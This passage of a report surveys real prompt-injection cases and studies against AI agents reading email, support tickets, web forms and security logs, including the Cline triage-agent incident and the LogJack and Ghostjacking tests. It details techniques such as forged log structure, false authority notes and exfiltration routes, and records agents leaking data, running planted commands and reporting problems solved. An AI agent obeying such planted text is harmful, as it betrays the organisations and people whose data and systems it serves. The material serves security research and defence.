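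All of these reports come from security companies, which publish the attacks they catch and have a product to sell. A company whose scanner followed an injected instruction would probably record a missed phishing email, if it noticed anything, and might never look for the hidden text. So the lack of confirmed successes is weak evidence that scanners are safe.

### A hunt that found flags and loan offers

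In September 2026, Noam Kochavi and Sarah Wolstencroft of Microsoft described a search for prompt injections in the mail that passes through the company's Defender service. They looked for Unicode tags, which are invisible copies of ordinary letters. These characters have almost no legitimate use in email, so they should have been a good sign of an attack.

The first version of the search often matched harmless messages that contained the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales. Each of these emojis consists of a plain flag followed by invisible tag characters that spell out the region. After the team excluded these emojis, most of the remaining hits came from security software, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

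On February 9, 2026, daily hits jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million. They peaked at 2.37 million later that month. The high volume continued until mid-May, except on weekends, when it stopped, as scheduled bulk mail often does.

The team examined a sample of the messages and found no instructions for an AI system. The emails offered business loans and credit lines, and the senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" to get past keyword filters. Spammers have long done this with other invisible characters, but these senders used characters from a set that research on AI attacks had recently made famous.

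The trick seems to have had little effect on Microsoft's own filters. Other checks, such as sender and link reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the hidden characters. Microsoft did not report how well other companies' filters caught the emails.

Statistics on hidden text can overstate the number of prompt injections. Anyone who had counted every email with invisible tags as an attempted injection would have reported an enormous attack on AI systems, when almost all of these emails were loan spam. The search could also have missed real injections. The team read only a sample, so a few could have been among the millions of emails, and a search for tags can't find instructions hidden in white text or in an HTML comment.

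### Text meant to steer an assistant

Attacks on assistants are rarer in real mail, though reports of them go back to at least July 2025. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described attacks on AI assistants that use malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. A year later, Proofpoint, another security firm, found criminals selling tools for indirect prompt injection by subscription on closed forums (Tarre, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, 2026). The advertisements suggest that sellers expect buyers, though they don't prove that the tools work.

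According to Mascellino, the main sample in Barracuda's report of October 7, 2026 looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, and the message had a trusted spam score. It included a locked attachment with the password in the email body, which lets the recipient open the file but makes it hard for a scanner to inspect.

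If the recipient ignored the email, its hidden text could still lead an assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary, and the recipient might then go back and open it. Arntz quotes software developer Apollo Raines, who says this could work because people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant." Experiments discussed later test how readily models follow hidden instructions to manipulate summaries and how readily people believe the results.

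Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction to add a false priority action to the summary. The action was to change a supplier's payment details so that the next payment would go to the attacker. This attack would work well against the nightly agent, because the agent turns messages into tasks. The false request would appear in the company's tracker next to real ones, under the agent's name instead of a stranger's.

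Neither example required an assistant that could take actions, because a summary was enough if an employee believed it. But Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was, and the published accounts don't show that the hidden text worked. They don't name an assistant that followed it or a company that lost money.

The clearest attempt to make an agent act came two weeks later, on October 22, 2026, when Sublime found an invoice fraud campaign with a hidden instruction. Sublime described the campaign in a post on October 26, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) gives a detailed account. The fraudsters sent invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. They posed as the chief executive or a co-founder of the target company, wrote mostly to its financial controller, included a fake email thread, and offered a 10% discount that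 was about to expire.

All of this is routine in invoice fraud. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails in which the sender also posed as the chief executive, forged an earlier thread and asked for a payment of nearly $50,000. The campaign relied on convincing accounts payable staff, who pay suppliers.

The fraudsters Sublime described hid an instruction in invisible Unicode tags, the same characters that Microsoft had been looking for, and also used formatting to hide it. The instruction directed an agent to forward the email and its invoice, unchanged, to an address that appeared to belong to the target's accounts payable department. Trent thinks the attackers had researched each company, because they included a version of the controller's username in the address.

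The attackers wanted to change the invoice's sender, whereas EchoLeak was aimed at data. An invoice from a stranger invites questions, but one forwarded from the financial controller's mailbox looks as though the controller has already approved it. Because the forwarded email would have stayed inside the company, a rule that stops an agent from writing to outsiders would not have blocked it. Checking for Willison's three conditions would not have revealed the danger either.

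Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, which could mean that the characters were stripped out before the model received them or that the model ignored them. Some included the instruction in their summary. Others identified it as an injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent mentions no agent that forwarded the invoice, either in these tests or at a target company. A model that repeats the instruction in a summary has read it but has not carried it out, and an agent without permission to forward mail could not have done so.

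## Support tickets, web forms and issue trackers

Companies invite strangers to submit support tickets and web forms, and open-source projects invite them to report bugs. The sender doesn't need to guess an address or get past a spam filter. Their text becomes a record in the organisation's own system, with a number, a status and an assignee, and soon looks much like the records that staff create.

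An agent that reads a ticket, form submission or issue usually has to act on it. A mail assistant can be useful if it only summarises, but a ticket agent may add labels, look up the customer's account, write a reply or run a program to reproduce a bug. It works with an insider's permissions, under an employee's login or an account the organisation set up for it. An outsider who plants an instruction in a ticket's title or comments can get the agent to use those permissions, either as soon as the ticket arrives or when an employee asks the agent for help with it.

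On some platforms, such as ServiceNow, agents can also pass instructions to one another, so the agent that reads a ticket may not be the one that acts on it.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use in their code editors or from the command line. Its makers keep the code on GitHub and take bug reports there as public issues. On December 21, 2025, they added a second agent to triage new issues by analysing each one and writing a first response.

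Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a triage agent that ran whenever someone opened an issue. GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs when something happens in a code repository, started the agent, which was Anthropic's Claude with permission to run shell commands. A setting allowed any GitHub user to trigger it, and the prompt template copied the issue's title straight into the prompt.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger before the end of the month. In *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), he reports that he tested it on his own copy of the repository and that Claude ran the planted command in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

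The triage agent could read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret it could access directly was its API key for Claude. But it shared a cache, where automated jobs save files to avoid downloading them again, with the nightly job that built and published test versions of Cline. An attacker who could run commands through the agent could swap files in the cache, and a change GitHub had made in November let them do it within minutes. The nightly job would then load and run the swapped files, giving the attacker access to Cline's publishing credentials.

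A credential stolen from Cline's nightly job, which publishes test versions, could also publish the version that everyone installs. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, and npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and package for its test versions and its normal releases.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer a week later, sent the chief executive a direct message on January 18, and emailed the company again on February 7. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes.

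Cline also began replacing its credentials that day, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, and took this as proof that the replacement was complete. On February 10 an anonymous sender emailed Khan, claiming to hold valid Cline credentials, including one for npm. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every credential and found no unauthorised releases.

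At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the bad one seven minutes later.

The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Probably fewer people were affected, because build servers and security scanners download packages too.

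The attacker had added one line, which made the installer also install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that users had not asked for. Everything else in the program matched the previous version. Cline reported that no user data had leaked, and the advisory rates the severity as low. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) suggested that someone wanted to prove the attack could work, and pointed out that the same line could have installed a password-stealing program.

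### How the thief may have got the token

Many accounts describe these events as one continuous attack. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" that Khan had disclosed. The software company Grith went further, stating in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (quoted in LWN, 2026) that the attacker got the token by injecting a prompt into an issue title.

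Cline has confirmed less than that. In its post-mortem, it acknowledges the flaw in the triage agent, the failure to revoke the token, and the token's use on February 17, but describes the route from an issue title to the token only as something an attacker "could" do. SafeDep noted that nobody had publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Khan wrote that the person behind the release had "presumably" exploited the same issue, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) uses the word "reportedly".

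The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the traces of a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks, and concluded that someone had apparently tampered with Cline's cache. Anyone who succeeded could have reached the npm token. The intruder didn't need Khan's private report, because the security firm Aikido had already publicly described this type of misconfiguration.

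The evidence is weakest for the first step. Khan called the triage agent the most obvious way in, but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Grith's post adds that the attacker found Khan's demonstration in Khan's test repository. It also states that Cline discovered the token mistake on February 11. That is hard to reconcile with the emails Khan published, in which Cline assured him on February 11 that the old tokens no longer worked and corrected itself only on February 17.

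If the inference is right, an injected instruction in a feed helped someone install unwanted software on strangers' computers. No one has shown that much harm from the injected web pages and emails found so far. The injection gave the attacker only initial access, and the attack also required a shared cache, a test credential with full publishing rights and a botched revocation. If the theft took place around the start of February, as the failed jobs suggest, Cline could have prevented it by acting on Khan's report in January.

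After the attack, Cline removed the triage agent, stopped using the cache in release jobs, and decided to give future automation read-only access and no shell. Staff must now test that a revoked credential no longer works. Cline also got rid of long-lived npm tokens. According to Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, the maintainers already had a more secure publishing process, but a long-lived token let the attacker bypass it.

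None of these changes makes a model better at recognising an injection. Cline concluded that letting a model run shell commands while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A triage agent can be useful with far fewer privileges, and a later section describes one such design.

### Support desks and coding tools

Researchers had demonstrated the same weakness in commercial ticket systems months before Cline added its agent. Jira Service Management, from the software company Atlassian, gives customers a web portal for requests, which staff handle in Jira alongside internal work. In May 2025 Atlassian released a connector that lets AI models read and change this data. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* (2025) describes as an open standard that Anthropic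 introduced in November 2024.

A month later, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), from the security firm Cato Networks, demonstrated an attack on a support desk that used the connector. The researchers played an outside customer who files a malicious ticket, which a support engineer then used Claude Sonnet to process. The model followed the planted instructions, collected internal data that the engineer could see and the customer could not, and wrote it into a reply on the ticket, which the customer could read just by opening the portal.

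Willison (2025) called this the classic lethal trifecta. Unusually, the data leaves in replies to customers. Microsoft could block the external image that EchoLeak relied on, but a support desk has to send replies. If the nightly agent had permission to answer tickets, it could send data out even on a network that blocked every other outside connection.

Waizel and colleagues also described, but did not carry out, an attack whose first aim is to install malware rather than steal data. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files an improvement request containing a planted instruction. When a product manager uses AI to write a reply, the instruction makes the AI post a comment on every open Jira issue with a link to a page that installs malware. Employees trust the link because it appears in their own tracker, and one of them opens it.

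In a general note to customers that doesn't mention Cato, Atlassian calls the use of AI programs with its products "a customer-elected action". It warns about prompt injection and suggests that customers give the agent as little access as possible and require a person's approval before it changes anything. Cato recommended a rule, which its own product can enforce, that blocks or reports every attempt by the connector to create, add or edit something. Blocking these attempts would have stopped the demonstration, but it would also stop the automatic replies, which are one reason to install the connector.

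In August 2025, Marina Simakov of the security firm Zenity demonstrated an attack on Cursor, a coding agent that developers can connect to Jira to work on tickets. Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025) explains the attack. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, manipulated tickets could be used to extract API keys, the secret codes programs use to log in to one another's services. An attacker may value these more than a support desk's customer records, since one key can give access to a whole service.

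The attacker may not need access to Jira, because many companies automatically copy customer requests into it from a support system such as Zendesk so developers can fix bugs. A complaint a stranger files in Zendesk can then reach a developer's coding agent as an internal task, with little to show that it came from outside.

Snyk Labs calls this combination a "toxic flow", and it closely resembles the lethal trifecta. Each part may work as its maker intended, which makes it hard to decide which company should fix the problem. Atlassian's note leaves most of the work to the customer, whether the AI program is Claude or Cursor.

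### Web forms that feed business agents

In April 2026, the start-up Capsule Security published two attacks on agents that read web forms. One, ShareLeak, targeted Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) and VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) describe how it worked.

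Capsule's researchers entered instructions in the comments field of a form on SharePoint, where companies share documents and lists. They made the comment look like a system message, which exploits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. Copilot Studio added the comment directly to the agent's instructions. The agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in SharePoint and emailed them to the researchers through Outlook.

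Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious during the test, but the data still went out. The software that monitors for data leaks did not intervene either, because the agent was allowed to send email and used the normal Outlook function.

Capsule found the flaw on November 24, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on December 5 and fixed it on January 15, 2026, without customers having to do anything. A week later Microsoft published an entry for it, CVE-2026-21520, which appears in MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and listed no known exploitation, as reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520 — Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

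VentureBeat does not describe a successful attack on the patched product. Its headline could suggest that the attack still worked after the fix, but it refers to the warning that failed to stop the data from leaving during Capsule's tests. Claw Times (2026) reported that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration".

Capsule's other attack, PipeLeak, targeted Agentforce, the agents that Salesforce sells with its customer relationship management (CRM) software. When a visitor fills in a contact form on a company's website, the software stores the entry as a "lead", a record of a possible customer, which an employee may ask an agent to review. In Capsule's test, the agent read an instruction planted in the form, fetched other leads from the database and sent them out by email. The employee saw no sign of this. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that his team never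 reached a limit on how much data the agent would send.

Two other teams have used the same kind of form against Agentforce, one before Capsule and one after:

- In September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on ForcedLeak, an attack by the security firm Noma. The researchers put the instruction in the form's description field and got the data out through a web address. Salesforce responded by limiting agents to a list of trusted addresses.
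- PipeLeak avoided that list by using email.
- In September 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, which got around the list itself. As Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains, the attack used the domain name system (DNS), which computers consult to find the numeric address of a website. A lookup can leak data if the attacker owns the domain and the data is part of the name. Zenity took company names and the sizes of deals. It had reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished the repair on August 18.

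Each of Salesforce's fixes blocked one route for getting data out. Attackers could still submit malicious prompts through the form, because it exists to let strangers write to the company. Blocking the routes helps, since each team had to find a new one, but it protects the data only if no route is left open.

### What counts as a flaw

Capsule sent similar reports to Microsoft and Salesforce, which classified them differently. Microsoft gave ShareLeak a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Capsule called this "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in an agent-building platform. Salesforce acknowledged the injection in PipeLeak but called the data leak "configuration-specific", because customers could have required a person to approve the agent's actions. According to Capsule, Salesforce had published neither a CVE number nor an advisory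 for PipeLeak by mid-April.

Whether a vendor calls a problem a vulnerability or a configuration issue matters even when customers have no patch to install. A security team that reads a CVE entry learns that the product was vulnerable until a certain date, so it knows to search its logs for signs of an attack. If the vendor calls the problem a configuration issue, each customer has to find out about the risky setting and change it.

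Salesforce's argument has some merit. The agent used permissions the customer had given it, and no vendor can promise that a model will never follow a planted instruction. A customer who lets an agent email strangers without supervision is taking a risk. But the vendor chooses the default settings, which Capsule's researchers saw as the deeper problem, according to CSO Online.

Paz also rejected the remedy. "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent," he told VentureBeat. But approval can be limited to certain operations. Claw Times reported that Salesforce later "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default before an agent sends an email. Agents can still read and sort leads on their own. Salesforce's changes may be why Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data*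 (2026) counted both flaws as patched.

Changing the default weakened Salesforce's claim that the problem lay in how customers had set up their agents. The change also has limits, because a busy employee may approve an email without reading it closely, and SalesBleed sent no email for anyone to approve.

Responsibility is even less clear in the Jira cases. Atlassian made the portal and the connector, other companies made the AI programs, and the customer connected them and decided what the AI programs could access. Waizel and colleagues wrote that the risk was "not about a specific vendor" but about a pattern. If they are right, no vendor has a clear duty to fix it.

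Like the firms that report on injected emails, Cato, Zenity and Capsule sell security products, and Capsule announced $7 million in funding on the day it published its attacks. Their demonstrations show that an attack can work on a real product, but the published accounts give no success rates and name no victims. The Cline case is the only one in which an attacker harmed real users, and the injection's role in it is still only inferred.

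| Case | Entry point | Permission misused | Vendor's reply | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's triage agent (2025–2026) | Title of a GitHub issue, if the inference about the theft is right | Running commands with access to a cache that the release job also used | No answer to Khan for more than five weeks; later called the delay unacceptable | Removed the agent, stopped using the cache in release jobs, ended long-lived npm tokens |
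| Cato: Jira Service Management (June 2025) | Customer's support ticket | A support engineer's access to internal data, and the ability to write in the ticket | General note calling the use of AI programs the customer's choice | Advice to limit access and require approval |
| Zenity: Cursor connected to Jira (August 2025) | Jira ticket, possibly copied from Zendesk | A coding agent's access to API keys | Atlassian's general note also covers this use | The same advice |
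| Noma: Agentforce, ForcedLeak (September 2025) | Description field of a lead form | Reading CRM data and contacting outside web addresses | Accepted and patched | List of trusted addresses |
| Capsule: Copilot Studio, ShareLeak (found November 2025) | Comments field of a SharePoint form | Reading customer lists and sending email | Confirmed within two weeks; assigned CVE-2026-21520 | Patch on Microsoft's side, January 15, 2026 |
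| Capsule: Agentforce, PipeLeak (April 2026) | Public lead form | Reading CRM data and sending email | "Configuration-specific"; no CVE number by mid-April | Human confirmation by default before an agent sends email |
| Zenity: Agentforce, SalesBleed (September 2026) | Public lead form | Querying CRM records and displaying links or images | Accepted and patched | Closed the gap in the trusted-address check, August 18, 2026 |

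## Security logs and alerts

A log is a running record of events on a computer system, such as logins, web requests and errors. Companies keep logs partly to catch intruders, so their systems record whatever goes wrong. If an outsider tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist or requests a page that doesn't exist, the server records that username or page address, so the outsider chooses some of the text in the log.

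An attacker can put text into the logs used as evidence of an attack, even if the attack fails. A firewall that blocks a malicious web request usually logs it, including whatever the attacker wrote in it.

Large organisations collect their logs in a central system, which groups suspicious events into alerts. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors these alerts and responds to attacks, usually gets far more than it can investigate. Many teams now have a language model sort the alerts, summarise incidents or suggest a response. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) treats the raw logs in such a pipeline as untrusted, the central system as semi-trusted, and the model as trusted but vulnerable. The central system may copy an outsider's words into an alert unchanged, and the model then receives them from the company's own security software.

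Outsiders can write only some fields in a log record. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) separates the fields that a cloud provider determines itself from those it copies from the client. The same division applies to most logs.

| Part of the record | Who or what determines it | Room for an outsider's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Time, type of event, error code | The system that keeps the log | None |
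| Network address of the visitor | The connection | None, because it has a fixed format |
| Username in a failed login | The visitor | Yes |
| Web address requested | The visitor | Yes, though encoding can garble it |
| Browser identification | The visitor's software, which can send any text | Yes |
| Name of a file in cloud storage | Whoever creates or requests the file | Yes |

Some companies also set up decoys, such as a storage folder with a tempting name that no employee has a reason to open. Any visit to the folder is suspicious. Manivannan and Alharthi built an agent that investigates these visits. They warn that a decoy increases the exposure to injection because it attracts intruders, and an intruder who can save files there can choose file names for the agent to read. They recommend shortening and escaping text from the client and marking it as data before the model receives it.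 Their prototype doesn't do this yet, and they consider it essential before anyone uses such a system for real work.

### Hiding an attack from an AI analyst

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested whether an intruder could use log text to stop a model from reporting an attack. For each test they generated 200 log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks, such as attempts to guess passwords or break into a database, and 80 were harmless. In each malicious entry, they planted text in a field that an outsider could write to. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then classified the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. The model had no tools, so the planted text could only affect what it wrote.

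The planted text was of four kinds:

- blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions and call the event benign;
- false claims of authority, such as a note that seemed to come from a SOC administrator who had approved the entry;
- forged structure, which imitated the end of the log followed by a finished verdict;
- instructions made to look like encoded data.

Pandey and Bhujang tested each kind against four prompt designs across three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. The plain prompt had no defence. The structured prompt labelled every field and described the contents as untrusted data. The sanitised prompt also removed suspicious phrases. The constrained prompt combined the structured prompt with a fixed set of permitted answers.

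Blunt commands never changed a classification, though they affected up to 15% of summaries. The fake encoded data never worked. The other two kinds of injection often succeeded.

| Task | Planted text | Plain | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
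| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

When the planted text was a blunt command, the model didn't classify any malicious entry as benign. The failures in the table therefore come from the planted text and not from an inability to recognise the attacks. They also fit the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge the source of a text largely by how it sounds.

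Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, but they also had the broadest definition of corruption. A summary counted as corrupted if it followed the planted instruction, left out the attack or ended with a false verdict. A classification counted only if the model labelled an attack benign, and a recommendation only if it advised against acting or escalating.

Pandey and Bhujang report that the corrupted summaries usually omitted or played down the attack without calling it benign, so a search for the word "benign" would miss most of them. For forged structure, they counted no summaries with an explicit benign verdict. But the example they print describes an obvious database attack as routine and benign, which makes that count doubtful.

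Across all tasks and all four kinds of planted text, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 11.8% with the constrained one. Two of the kinds rarely or never worked, which lowers both averages. For false authority and forged structure, the two kinds an attacker would use after trying all four, the average fell from about 50% to 24%.

Constraining the model's answers sometimes made attacks more effective. False authority changed 15% of classifications under the structured prompt but 33% when the answers were also constrained. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model had already accepted the false claim, and that having fewer answers to choose from pushed more decisions towards "benign". They did not test this explanation. A list of permitted answers can keep an attacker's words out of a report, but an attacker can still push the model towards "benign" because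 the list has to include it.

The study also included a simulated analyst, based on earlier research, which predicted that blunt commands would change 92% of classifications under the plain prompt. The actual figure was zero. Results from older models can evidently mislead, and so can Pandey and Bhujang's own figures, since the only model they tested, GPT-4o-mini, is a small one from 2024.

Their logs were also synthetic. A real logging system may cut off or alter an outsider's text before a model receives it. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, Seymour traced which attacker-written fields survive in a working company pipeline.

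### A false diagnosis

Plausible lies also worked better than commands on agents that repair faults. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested agents that investigate problems in an online service and propose a repair. Acting as an attacker with no login and no knowledge of the agent, they sent requests that the service would reject and log. The requests contained a false explanation for the errors and a harmful repair, such as returning a program to an old version with a known security flaw. The burst of errors also set off an alert, which started the agent.

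AI agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials by Pasquini and colleagues. The trials covered three test services, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The attack worked 82% of the time even on a service that recorded only web addresses, whose encoding garbled the planted text. Another model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's. The team checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes.

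Ten standard injection phrases all failed in the setup that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of these trials and ignored it in most of the others.

The difference probably arises because the agent is searching the log for an explanation of the fault, so an injected explanation fits its task, while a command to drop the task is out of place. Injecting an explanation is therefore close to content poisoning.

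The agents sometimes made the attacker's false claim more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not mentioned, and added it to the diagnosis, so an engineer reviewing the report would have seen a correct internal detail alongside the false cause.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that replaces outsiders' text with labels before the agent reads the log. For example, a username in a failed login becomes "User#12". The defence stopped every attack when they repeated the tests, but it depends on finding every field that an outsider can fill.

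Replacing visitors' text with labels loses little useful information when an agent is diagnosing a fault, because the cause rarely depends on a visitor's exact words. The choice is harder for a security operations center (SOC), which may need that text as evidence. If someone attacks a database through a URL, the evidence is in the URL, and replacing it with a label would remove that evidence along with any prompt injection.

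### From a log entry to a command

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that debug cloud systems, using tools to read logs and run commands. Shah wrote 32 attacks and placed them in realistic logs, error reports and build records. Many looked like ordinary repair notes, with a made-up reference to a company procedure. If an agent tried to run a command, the test software intercepted it, so nothing was damaged.

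Shah ran each attack five times on eight models, for a total of 160 trials per model. In the main test, Shah told the agent in the prompt that it could investigate and fix problems. Shah also ran ten harmless records five times each to measure how often a model tried something dangerous without an attack.

| Model | Tried the planted command word for word | Tried any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Tried a dangerous command on harmless records |
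|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 9% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 72% | 0% |

The success of an attack depended heavily on its wording. One obvious attack failed against GPT-4o in all five trials, but the model ran a command disguised as a company procedure in all five. In one case, Devstral treated the log as an authority on what to do, justifying a planted command on the grounds that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

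Llama's results on harmless records suggest that this habit can be dangerous even without an attacker. Among them, Shah included records of repairs that staff had already completed, to test whether a model would run the old commands again.

Telling the agents to report their findings and not carry out repairs made most models less likely to try planted commands. Gemini tried them in 1.9% of trials, down from 53.8%, but Llama still did so in 30%. No other model exceeded 0.6%. The agents kept their tools, so the restriction existed only in the prompt.

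A third prompt pushed the agents to carry out any fix they identified. Shah gives results for six attacks that would have let an outsider run code on the company's systems. GPT-4o tried the planted code in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22 in the main test. Four other models also tried it more often, Llama tried it less often, and neither Claude model tried it under any prompt.

These percentages depend on the attacks that one researcher wrote. The 160 trials used 32 texts, five times each, and in the examples Shah describes, all five repeats had the same result, so the figures are less precise than they would be with 160 separate attacks. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns and did not check how accurate this was. Agents in real use often have narrower tools, and two of the three models with the highest rates, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, date from 2024.

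### Why noticing an attack was not enough

Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the attack in 115 of 160 trials, but it tried to run a dangerous command in 31. None of these was the planted command; they were checks and repairs Sonnet had come up with itself. It tried no dangerous commands on the harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it. The comparison is less clear for Claude Opus 4.6, which tried dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless records than on attacks.

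Sonnet's totals don't prove that it noticed an attack and tried something dangerous in the same trial. The two counts add up to only 146, so they might not overlap. The test also ended at the first dangerous command, so the model couldn't remark on the attack afterwards.

Other results are stronger evidence that noticing an attack and resisting it are separate abilities. GPT-4o and Devstral noticed attacks about equally often, in 15 and 16 trials, but GPT-4o tried the planted command more than three times as often. In a case that Shah describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have sent data out, but still ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

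A likely reason is that the injected text stays in the model's input even after the model has pointed out the attack in its output. Gemini's case suggests that a model may also reject the part that looks like an attack and treat the rest as useful advice.

Tests need to score whether an agent repeats a planted instruction separately from whether it follows it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks on agents, counts an attack as successful only if it influences the agent's actions or decisions, so an agent that quotes a planted instruction but declines to follow it passes.

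### Filters that missed the log entries

Shah also ran the 32 attacks through filters that companies sell or publish to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, the most obvious. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter does not inspect the text that tools return, so it never checked the logs.

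The filters recognised the same attacks when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. Shah attributes the difference to timestamps, service names and error messages, which make a planted command look like routine operations, whereas the filters were trained on more direct attacks. Pasquini and colleagues likewise found that their false diagnoses got past detectors from Microsoft and Meta. When Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, the company replied that ways around its safety filters were outside the scope of its reward programme.

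*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that uses a language model to judge whether a log entry merely describes an attack or contains instructions. The filter raised detection from 25.0% to 94.5% and blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The paper combines it with a remediation agent that can choose only from approved actions.

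Differences in the planted texts probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Koutidis and colleagues took theirs from public collections of harmful requests for testing chatbots, and such requests stand out in a server log. Shah's attacks looked like advice from a colleague. The better filter had a median delay of about 14 seconds per request on the researchers' single computer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the model alone. That might suit an agent that reviews a few serious alerts overnight, but not one that reads every log line as it arrives.

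### Attacks on products in use

In August 2026, the security start-up Tenet demonstrated an attack on AI agents through firewall logs. According to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the researchers sent a malicious request to a website protected by Cloudflare, a company that routes and filters web traffic. Cloudflare's firewall blocked the request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the log, changed the website's settings so that its address led to the attacker's site, and reported the problem as solved.

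Tenet says this worked 9 times out of 10 against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The two Claude models in LogJack rarely or never ran a planted command, but Shah used a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can keep changing the wording. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet had one AI agent revise an attack after each refusal until the target accepted it.

The researchers could also fake an alert in Datadog, a monitoring service. Datadog gives customers a key for their public web pages, and an attacker with a key can send it a false "urgent diagnostic" alert. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys exposed online. In the demonstration, an engineer asked an agent to check for errors, and the agent read the alert, ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026)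 adds that attackers could leave instructions in the agent's memory and settings to keep their access. Tenet ran these demonstrations itself and sells protection against rogue agents.

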